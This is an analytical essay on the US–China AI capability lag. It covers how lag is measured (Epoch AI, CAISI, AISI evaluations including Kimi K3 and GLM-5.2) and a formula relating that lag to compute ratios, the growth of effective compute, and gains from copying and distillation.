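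In a 1990 paper, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained why some followers learn more than others from the same information. They called a firm's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside knowledge its *absorptive capacity*. This ability depends on what the firm already knows, much of which comes from its own research, so research makes it easier to use other people's ideas as well as producing new ones. Cohen and Levinthal supported this with data on American manufacturers' research spending and a survey of those firms' research managers. Their evidence shows a pattern across industries but doesn't trace any single attempt to copy.

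If they are right, some of what MiniMax and Zhipu spend on experiments pays for the ability to copy. In the cost formula, past experiments reduce I, the cost of learning to use what the follower copies. A developer that stopped experimenting and relied on its rivals' papers would gradually learn less from them. This could also explain why DeepMind, which already had the necessary engineers, data and compute, overtook GPT-3 so much faster than others reproduced it.

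Training an AI model resembles developing a modern fighter jet in some ways. Changing one part can disrupt another, as Yu and colleagues found, and full-scale runs can have problems that did not appear in small tests. A run on thousands of chips also takes many people with different skills. RoseTTAFold's developers had a good outline of AlphaFold 2's method and still fell short of its accuracy.

But a follower in AI can usually find out much sooner whether it has succeeded. Yu and colleagues could measure every change against a mathematics test, whereas the physicists at Livermore couldn't set off a bomb to check their design. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so a working training program from one team can run in another laboratory the next day, while an aircraft maker with stolen engine drawings still has to produce parts to within a tenth of a millimetre. Cottier uses the term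 "diffusion cascade" for the way the spread of tools, datasets and smaller models helps others build a large model.

AI also has many more people practising. The biggest Chinese developers train new models every year, so their engineers keep learning instead of starting from a paper after a long break. These developers are probably closer to Germany's shipbuilders than to China's makers of stealth fighters, at least while they can buy the same chips and use the same software as their rivals. A developer that switches to unfamiliar chips has to relearn some of the engineering.

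### AI agents as substitutes for experience

AI agents (models that can write and run code over many steps) may soon supply much of the know-how that followers lack. An agent trained on thousands of papers, programs and error reports could help an inexperienced team diagnose a failed training run.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests how well AI agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. Checklists split the work into 8,316 items. The best agent tested at launch, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while machine learning PhD students and graduates scored 41.4% after 48 hours.

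The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, published two months later, is based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. For each of 19 records, the agent gets the previous record's code and has to match the new record. It may also get hints, which range from a short program outline to a description like those in research papers. The agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints.

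These scores come from models several generations old, and newer models are much better at programming, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what agents can do today. In both tests, the agent is given a description of a method and has to make it work on a few chips at most. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether an agent could keep a run going across thousands of chips, or discover a detail missing from the description.

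An AI agent could in principle have found the fixes in *DAPO* by noticing that the model's answers had become too similar, changing a setting and trying again, but each attempt would have needed another reinforcement learning run. Agents can make up for a shortage of engineers more easily than a shortage of chips, so they would have helped EleutherAI's volunteers in 2021 more than they help an experienced Chinese developer now. They could still save such a developer some chip time by catching mistakes before a run starts.

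Agents could also widen the gap. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that agents were speeding up AI research noticeably but not dramatically, and expected this to change within a few years. Frontier developers can run more copies of the best models on their own research, so they could extend their lead even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. A follower can buy access to the same models and get help with problems the leader solved long ago, but the leader can use a newer agent before selling it.

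## How far Chinese models trail and whether the lag is shrinking

Most estimates from broad sets of tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The number depends on which tests researchers use and which dates they count from, so the same model can be six weeks behind by one method and five months behind by another.

### Calculating a lag

Epoch AI compares the two countries on the ECI. For any given day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the best American model scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since then. Some of its scores for 2025 make a convenient example:

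| Model | Country | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 25 March | 144.03 |
| o3 | US | 16 April | 146.76 |
| Grok 4 | US | 9 July | 147.42 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | China | 25 July | 145.26 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 24 September | 145.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 18 November | 153.99 |

When Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, the earliest American model more than a point ahead of it was o3, which had come out 100 days before, a lag of 3.3 months. Epoch AI gives four months as the minimum, so its calculation must differ slightly. No Chinese model passed o3 in the rest of the year, so the lag grew daily and reached 8.5 months on 31 December. The lag always grows between a follower's releases and drops when the follower releases a better model.

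Small errors in the scores can also change the measured lag. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as equal to o3, and the lag on 31 December would have run from Grok 4's release and been only 5.7 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max is 13 points wide, so the lag on any single date is weak evidence. The average lag from 2023 to the end of 2025, which was seven months, is more reliable. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

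### Looking forward instead of back

These are backward-looking lags. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long followers will need to match today's frontier.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag in two ways for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3's estimated ECI score was 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, had a higher estimated score of 161. If Chinese scores kept rising at the same rate, a Chinese model would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

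Both figures can be right, because the backward-looking lag doesn't include any progress the leader has made since it passed the follower's level. By that measure, Kimi K3 would still have been about five months behind if Mythos Preview had scored 200. The forecast depends on the Chinese trend continuing and on a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own version of the index.

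### Before the release date

Both kinds of lag usually count from release dates. The lag between laboratories also depends on how long each one holds its model back:

lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Measured from the end of training, the 14-month lag of May 2024 becomes 21 months, minus however long the Chinese developer held back its own model. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. The public didn't get a related model, Claude Fable 5, until June. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, that was a delay of about 114 days.

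If leading developers now generally release models sooner after training, the lag between laboratories has shrunk more than release dates suggest. But two models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the date for Mythos is assumed.

### Months and points

A lag in months can shrink even if the follower gets no closer in capability. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose by 4.2 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024, and by 24 points in the next 17 months, to Gemini 3 Pro. A follower 4.2 points behind in June 2024 was 15 months behind. At the later pace, the same gap would be a three-month lag.

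At the end of 2025, Qwen3-Max was 8.7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. That gap is twice the one in this example, but the lag was 8.5 months instead of 15. The comparison assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, which is hard to check. Conversely, a slower frontier would make a follower's lag look longer.

Measuring the gap in months is better for estimating how long a rival will take to match a new capability, while measuring it in points is better for judging how much more the leader's models can do until then.

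### Other measurements

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later model from Zhipu. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each generation.

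| Measured by | What it compares | Models from | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 2023 to autumn 2025 | 3.5 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, four subjects | June 2026 | 6 |
| AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
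| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match the first reasoning model | 2024 to 2025 | 8.5 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match the first strong agents | 2025 to 2026 | 4.8 to 6 |

Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models is half its average for Chinese models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the reason is that the open-weight average includes American models, and in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model. Epoch AI also counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, which is a looser test than the one-point threshold it used for Chinese models. And it averaged only over levels that open models had already reached, which left out gaps that had not yet closed. The 90% interval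 for the open-weight lag is 1.1 to 5.3 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data, gave a lag of four to eight months for open models in December 2025.

Like the ECI, CAISI's method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

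Some of the fall in the lag, from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, probably comes from CAISI changing its tests. The first evaluation included abstract reasoning, where V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, and the second left it out. On the seven tests in the second report that did not involve hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other.

AISI's range of four to seven months combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier for hacking even when it was new, so V4 trailed by more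 than seven months on this test. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has few of them, and because a model that gets stuck may be bad at long plans rather than at hacking.

The catch-up times that Cloutier and colleagues give roughly halve with each generation, which implies about 17 months for the first generation. But they measure only the time until an open model matches the first closed model of a generation. In the latest generation, that took 4.8 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic together released a frontier model every 51 days on average, so they had released about three more by then. The starting point is also debatable, because the 4.8 months run from Claude Opus 4.5, though GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests and open models took six months to match it. The halving is decent evidence that rivals copy each new kind of model sooner than the last, but much weaker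 evidence of how far they are from the frontier on a given day.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026, many people came to believe that the lag had nearly gone because of Kimi K3. NDTV reported that it was the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disputed the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag and wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

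A week after the launch, Bloomberg Intelligence said that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% on test scores in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). A percentage gap in scores doesn't measure how far behind Chinese models are in time, and it tends to shrink as both countries' models approach a test's maximum score.

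According to scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. The ECI also draws on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Kimi K3's ECI score is provisional, because scaling01 estimated it from the first results, some of them reported by Moonshot itself. The score's 90% range is 153.9 to 158.2.

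Moonshot had published scores on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12, but none of the 35 tested hacking. The British and American institutes did this together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), using ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and the same simulated network attack as before:

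| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American score on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months.

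Comparisons should stay within one round of testing, because a model's score can change between rounds. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on ExploitBench, and the joint assessment gave it 24% two weeks later.

### Which way the estimates err

Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, which makes a lag look shorter than it is. V4 was about level with two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public. On one of the non-public tests, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On public mathematics contests they were nearly equal, with V4 scoring 96 to 97% and GPT-5.5 scoring 96 to 100%. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to public tests, or the contests may have become too easy to separate the two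 models. DeepSeek also estimated a longer lag than its chosen tests suggest. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes its technical paper as saying that V4 trailed the frontier by about three to six months.

Release delays can also hide part of the lag. scaling01 thinks American developers' more thorough safety testing could hide about a month of it, and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models when Kimi K3 came out.

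Other biases make followers look worse. AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without the prompt that Zhipu recommends. Epoch AI calculated the average lag of open models before it had scored some of the newest ones. The institutes also tested American models on hacking with some safeguards switched off, so they compared Chinese models with versions that ordinary customers can't use.

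Price matters as well, because AISI gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same budget. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4. The price of one Opus attempt would cover about 70 with V4, though extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

The biases that make followers look closer to the frontier seem to be larger than those that make them look further behind. The choice of benchmarks alone changed V4's measured lag by six months, while the known handicaps in testing amount to a few percentage points. The true lag in general capability is therefore more likely to be near the top of the usual range than the bottom.

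### The autumn of 2026

In September, a Mozilla report put open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, the outlet warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the lag could grow to nine months.

The evidence for a nine-month lag is thin. Tom's Hardware gives no calculation, but cites an Epoch AI finding that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. It describes this as a gap in intelligence, although Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only hacking. Tom's Hardware also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so nobody can tell from these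 scores how much of the 18-point difference is new.

Delayed releases are a better reason to expect a longer lag. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Zhipu may postpone GLM-5.5 to 2027 and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 may slip to mid-2027. The reported causes are tighter American limits on computing power and better defences against distillation. Moonshot had been releasing a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses access to data centres abroad.

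American models passed Kimi K3's estimated level in early March 2026. If no Chinese developer improved on it, the lag would reach nine months in early December and 15 months by June 2027, however slowly the frontier moved. These figures are upper limits because Moonshot has already released Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu GLM-5.4.

The broad measurements don't yet show a lasting change in the lag. Chinese models were 8.5 months behind on the ECI at the end of 2025 and about 5 months behind when Kimi K3 came out. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put them 6.5 months behind across dozens of tests, close to the average lag since 2023.

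## Does a small lag show that less compute is enough?

If capability depends only on effective compute, a follower's lag is the time since the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now. Suppose the leader has four times as much as the follower and doubles its effective compute every three months. Two doublings ago, the leader had what the follower has today, so the follower is six months behind.

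The general formula uses R, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and the copying gain, M:

lag = ln(R / M) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the growth rate of the leader's effective compute, counting growth from both extra chips and better methods. If effective compute grows G-fold a year, g is ln G and the lag is measured in years.

The formula assumes that the leader's growth is steady during the lag. It also treats M as a single number, although a follower can copy some skills more easily than others. Copying aside, it assumes that both developers use their compute equally well. If the follower's own engineering makes its compute A times as productive, A × M replaces M. When M is larger than R, the formula puts the follower ahead of the leader, which copying alone can't normally achieve. M must therefore shrink as the follower catches up and has less left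 to copy.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has estimated how much distillation shortens the American lead. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, IFP puts the compute of the top American developers at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones, counting the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. From the past relation between compute and capability, IFP concludes that this gap alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind. It estimates that distillation cuts that lag by about 6.5 months, which leaves about 6.5, close to the average of seven months that Epoch AI measured.

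In the formula, if R is 16 and M is 1, a 13-month lag implies that the leader's effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it grows fourfold in 6.5 months. Recovering half the lag therefore cuts the compute gap from 16-fold to fourfold, not eightfold, so M is 4. This is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The figure for distillation is the weakest part of the estimate. IFP calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, in which smaller models were trained on R1's written reasoning. One of these models' scores on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times. To express such a gain as compute, a researcher has to estimate how much more training the small model would have needed to reach the same score without R1's reasoning.

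The answer depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI looked at the same experiments and found a compute saving of several times on GPQA and more than 100 times on MATH. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a 3-fold saving equals about 5 months of growth, a 5-fold saving 7.5 months, and a 100-fold saving almost 22 months. A 100-fold saving would put a follower with a sixteenth of the compute well ahead of the leader, which hasn't happened on broad tests. ChinaTalk says that evidence for the calibration is scarce, and that other estimates fall in a similar range but vary considerably.

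Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gives distillation a similar share. Hindustan Times reports a lag of three to six months and Khan's estimate that it could almost double without distillation. If the lag exactly doubles, M is the square root of R, whatever the growth rate, so with R at 16, M is again 4. At that R, a six-month lag that doubles to 12 implies 16-fold growth a year, close to IFP's figure, but a three-month lag that doubles to six implies 256-fold growth a year. Hindustan Times gives no calculation behind Khan's estimate, so the estimate adds little independent support.

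ChinaTalk's author suspects that the total gain from following is larger than 6.5 months, because IFP counted only distillation. Chinese developers can also buy datasets and RL environments for less after a few months, hear about American techniques, and perhaps steal models. The author separately adds two months to the lag, since American developers tend to wait longer before releasing their best models.

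These two adjustments are hard to combine. If R is 16 and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a true lag of nine months allows an M of only 2.3. For M to be 4 with the same lag, a 16-fold compute advantage would have to equal 18 months of progress, so the leader's effective compute would be growing only about sixfold a year. Training compute alone grows about fivefold a year, so better methods would be adding very little.

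### Other values that fit the same lag

With R at 16, a lag of 6.5 months fits many combinations of copying and growth:

| M | Gap left after copying | Yearly growth needed | Lag without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16× | 167× | 6.5 months |
| 2 | 8× | 46× | 8.7 months |
| 4 | 4× | 13× | 13 months |
| 8 | 2× | 3.6× | 26 months |

If M is 4, copying halves the lead that American compute would otherwise give. If M is 1, copying doesn't reduce the lead, and a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of only 6.5 months because the frontier moves so fast. We can't tell which is true from the lag and the compute ratio alone.

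The difference would show if conditions changed. If Chinese developers could no longer copy, the lag would eventually double if M is 4 but stay the same if M is 1. Doubling their chips would shorten the lag by 3.3 months at 13-fold growth, but by only 1.6 months at 167-fold growth.

Even with M at 1, a short lag wouldn't mean that compute is unimportant. To stay 6.5 months behind, the follower would also have to increase its effective compute 167-fold a year. It could reach each capability a little later with less compute than the leader, as long as its supply kept growing as fast as the leader's.

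The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind so consistently since early 2025 that repeated cycles of distillation and release are a better explanation than independent innovation. But the formula gives a constant lag whenever R/M and g are constant, including when M is 1. The lag also wasn't very steady. On Epoch AI's index, it was 8.5 months at the end of 2025 and about five months when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026.

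SCSP is more careful, saying that benchmark data alone can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. By its approximate readings of Epoch AI's index, the American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns that Anthropic has documented. This is a reason to doubt that distillation on that scale caused the narrowing, although earlier copying may have gone unnoticed.

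### How fast the leader's effective compute grows

Estimates of growth don't depend on comparing Chinese and American models, so they can help narrow down M. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold, close to the 13-fold growth implied by IFP. For effective compute to grow 167-fold, methods would have to improve about 33-fold a year.

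Among the central estimates of catch-up efficiency, only MIRI's weighted average of 60-fold is that high, and it is the wrong number for g. MIRI included distilled models, so using its figure here would count copying as the leader's own progress. The figure also covers only old capabilities, and methods at the frontier probably improve more slowly. A critic of MIRI's analysis similarly distinguished progress in the most efficient methods from progress in efficiency among the most capable models. The formula should use the efficiency of the most capable models, because a method doesn't add to the leader's lead until the leader has used it in a large model.

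M also has an upper limit. Even if methods didn't improve at all, fivefold growth in compute a year would make a 6.5-month lag equal to a 2.4-fold gap in effective compute. With R at 16, M could then be at most 6.7.

### How large the compute gap is

A short lag could also mean that Chinese developers have more compute than people think. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States. It puts smuggled chips in the second part, along with distillation, purchased RL environments and espionage. In the formula, smuggled chips lower R while the other items raise M, but the two have the same effect on the lag. At 13-fold growth, the lag is 6.5 months whether R is 4 with no copying or R is 16 with an M of 4.

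American chips are a large part of China's supply. 80,000 Hours estimates that they will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies rent them in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just under the export limits. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips.

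IFP's ratio already includes rented chips, so they can't explain why the lag is shorter than the ratio predicts. For unrecorded chips to explain the whole difference, they would have to bring the Chinese total to four times the known figure. The $160 million in that smuggling case is small compared with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, though investigators presumably find only some of the smuggled chips.

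The ratio is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. ChinaTalk gives 16 as the ratio between the top American and Chinese developers, whereas 80,000 Hours gives it as the ratio between the two countries. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the American advantage at five times, and notes that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses, so a national total can be a poor guide to what any one developer has. Comparing individual companies gives larger gaps. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

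The compute ratio for a single training run can be much smaller than the ratio of total compute. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers of Nvidia chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, more than the 2,048 DeepSeek used to train V3.

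Serving customers also takes a larger share of the leaders' compute. OpenAI used about half of its capacity for R&D at the end of 2025. If Chinese developers, which have fewer users abroad and less revenue, could use three-quarters of theirs for R&D, a 16-fold gap in total compute would be about an 11-fold gap in R&D compute.

The table gives the M that would produce a 6.5-month lag at several compute ratios, if the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year.

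| Yearly improvement in methods | Total growth | M if R = 16 | M if R = 10 | M if R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 6× | 30× | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10× | 50× | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 33× | 167× | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A value below 1 means that the follower gets less from its compute than the leader does, for example because its methods are worse. If R is 16, M is between about 2 and 4 under the more credible growth rates. If R is 5, there may be no gain left to attribute to copying. The dispute about copying is therefore largely a dispute about how many chips Chinese developers have. An R of 5 with little copying would show that Chinese developers are less short of compute than proponents of the argument assume, not that less compute is enough.

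### Engineering or copying

Epoch AI's compute estimates for R1 and o1 allow a rough check on M that doesn't use the lag between countries. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten. Seven months of general progress, at 3× to 10× a year, would explain a factor of about 2 to 4. The remaining factor of 2.5 to 5 would reflect copying, DeepSeek's own engineering and errors in the speculative o1 estimate. Like the lag, this comparison gives only the product A × M.

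*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese progress is due mostly to engineering rather than distillation, and that losing access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not stop or substantially slow it. The paper accepts that text from frontier models gives a new model a good start in reasoning, especially if developers add it partway through pre-training. Lambert's reading of Anthropic's February accusations, published in Interconnects, gives this view some support. He wrote that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which a developer can do with many different models, and called the effect of the reported Claude use "very mixed".

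The best argument for this position is that Chinese developers have a record of original work on efficiency. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which is otherwise about the dangers of imitation, says they lead the world in research on making models more efficient. They have had a strong reason to do this research, since they couldn't simply buy more chips. If it made each chip four times as productive for them as for their rivals, A would be 4, and copying would not be needed to explain the lag.

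But that would have to be a lasting advantage over American methods. DeepSeek publishes its main ideas, so American developers can use them within months. ChinaTalk makes this objection and adds that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. Some of the advantage may still last, because skill at getting the most out of scarce chips is partly tacit. But no one has measured an efficiency advantage close to fourfold over the best American developers, and those developers don't publish the information needed for the comparison.

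Differences between skills point more towards copying. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers have taken most from American models in agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps), and that they are also closest to the frontier there. If R and g alone determined the lag, it should be about the same for every skill. However, developers may have put more of their own effort into coding because customers pay for it, which would produce the same pattern.

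ByteDance may be a better test. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that its AI division would stop distilling other companies' models, and acknowledged that this was making ByteDance fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. ByteDance is among the richest Chinese developers, so if it fell further and further behind poorer rivals that still distill, that would be good evidence for a large M. The only evidence so far is Zhang's remark, which became public through a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase.

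A longer lag after the autumn of 2026 would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a higher R as easily as from a lower M. Anthropic says its new defences cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%, but Tom's Hardware reports that the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at around the same time.

The chip shortage may itself cause some of the copying. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a lack of chips and good data led some Chinese developers to distill from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. If so, M is large partly because R is. With more chips, these developers would copy less, and their lag would shrink by less than the formula predicts for a fixed M.

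Copying can also affect what a developer tries to build. AI Under Heaven cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. If so, DeepSeek's whole language-model programme depended on an American company first showing what was possible, and comparing training compute would not reveal that dependence.

### The case that less compute is enough

Kimi K3 is the best evidence for the view that less compute is enough. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that a near-frontier model that costs 40% less and that companies can run themselves may suit many customers better than the strongest model. Such a model also weakens the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on ever-larger data centres. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence draws a similar contrast between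 American developers, which use plentiful chips to push performance, and Chinese developers, which work more efficiently.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho disagrees with the conclusion but gives a good reason why scarce compute might help. A developer with small training runs can try an unusual method that might save a lot of compute, because it loses little if the method fails. A developer whose runs are many times larger would lose more, so it may stick to methods it knows.

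This case is strongest for customers who need a given level of performance and don't mind getting it some months late. The value of M doesn't matter to them, nor does the reason the follower needs less compute. The case is much weaker as a claim about reaching the frontier, because some of the saving exists only after a leader has done the search. Axios reports the American reply that Kimi may owe much to distilled American models and restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters investigation for The Straits Times likewise found that distillation is widely used, but said it can't remove the need for advanced computing power.

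Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, often appears on this side of the debate. 80,000 Hours lists him among those who said after DeepSeek's success that the export controls had failed, and quotes his warning that China is "just nanoseconds behind". But his best-known argument is about hardware. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) quotes him as saying that China has made enormous progress and is "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman agree that Chinese chips are catching up on several measures, but don't expect China to overtake the West in AI compute soon. If Huang is right, Chinese developers will have more compute and R will fall, but that doesn't show that they can do as well with less.

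### The case that the lag depends on American technology

Anthropic says that Chinese developers have world-class talent but are limited by compute. It believes they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Loopholes lower R and distillation raises M, so together they can explain the lag without an extreme value for either. For example, if loopholes reduced R from 16 to 10, an M of 2.3 would be enough at 15-fold growth.

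Some Chinese executives partly agree. LatePost, the technology blog, paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to surpass Claude that way. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality. But both men were encouraging original research, and neither estimated how far behind Chinese models would be without copying.

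80,000 Hours goes further than the evidence allows when it attributes to distillation the difference between the 13-month lag that compute alone predicts and the 6.5-month lag it reports. Better engineering, unrecorded chips and an error in the 13-month prediction could each explain some of that difference. IFP's separate calibration on R1, despite its weaknesses, is therefore important to the argument, because without it the copying gain would just be whatever the compute estimate leaves unexplained.

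### Anson Ho's verdict

Ho takes a position between these two. He doubts that innovation favours developers with little compute, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute. Companies with a lot of it produced the transformer, the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and data, and the first reasoning models. Developers with more and less compute can copy each other's methods, so he sees distillation as the only substantial advantage for those with less. He guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold.

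He concludes that compute matters most in deciding who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for having ten times less compute. He doesn't rule out that it could, particularly if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, and he says he has little evidence.

If "several-fold" means three- to fivefold, then with 15-fold growth Ho's view implies a lag of three to five months at R = 10, or five to seven months at R = 16. The measured lag is about what we should expect if compute dominates, so it isn't evidence against that view. Ho also guesses that the compute gap between the two countries hasn't changed much, which would explain why the capability gap hasn't either.

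His verdict fits the independent estimates better than the alternatives do. An M of 1 requires either implausibly fast growth or a compute ratio near the lowest estimates, and an M above about 7 is impossible at a ratio of 16 if training compute is growing fivefold. But once uncertainty in R is included, M could still be anywhere from roughly 1 to 4, so copying could be a minor help or account for half of the difference.

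### Who benefits from each answer

Several participants in the dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Huang responds to the controls by proposing to sell more of them to China, so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts", yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. 80,000 Hours cites a New York Times finding that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved his position.

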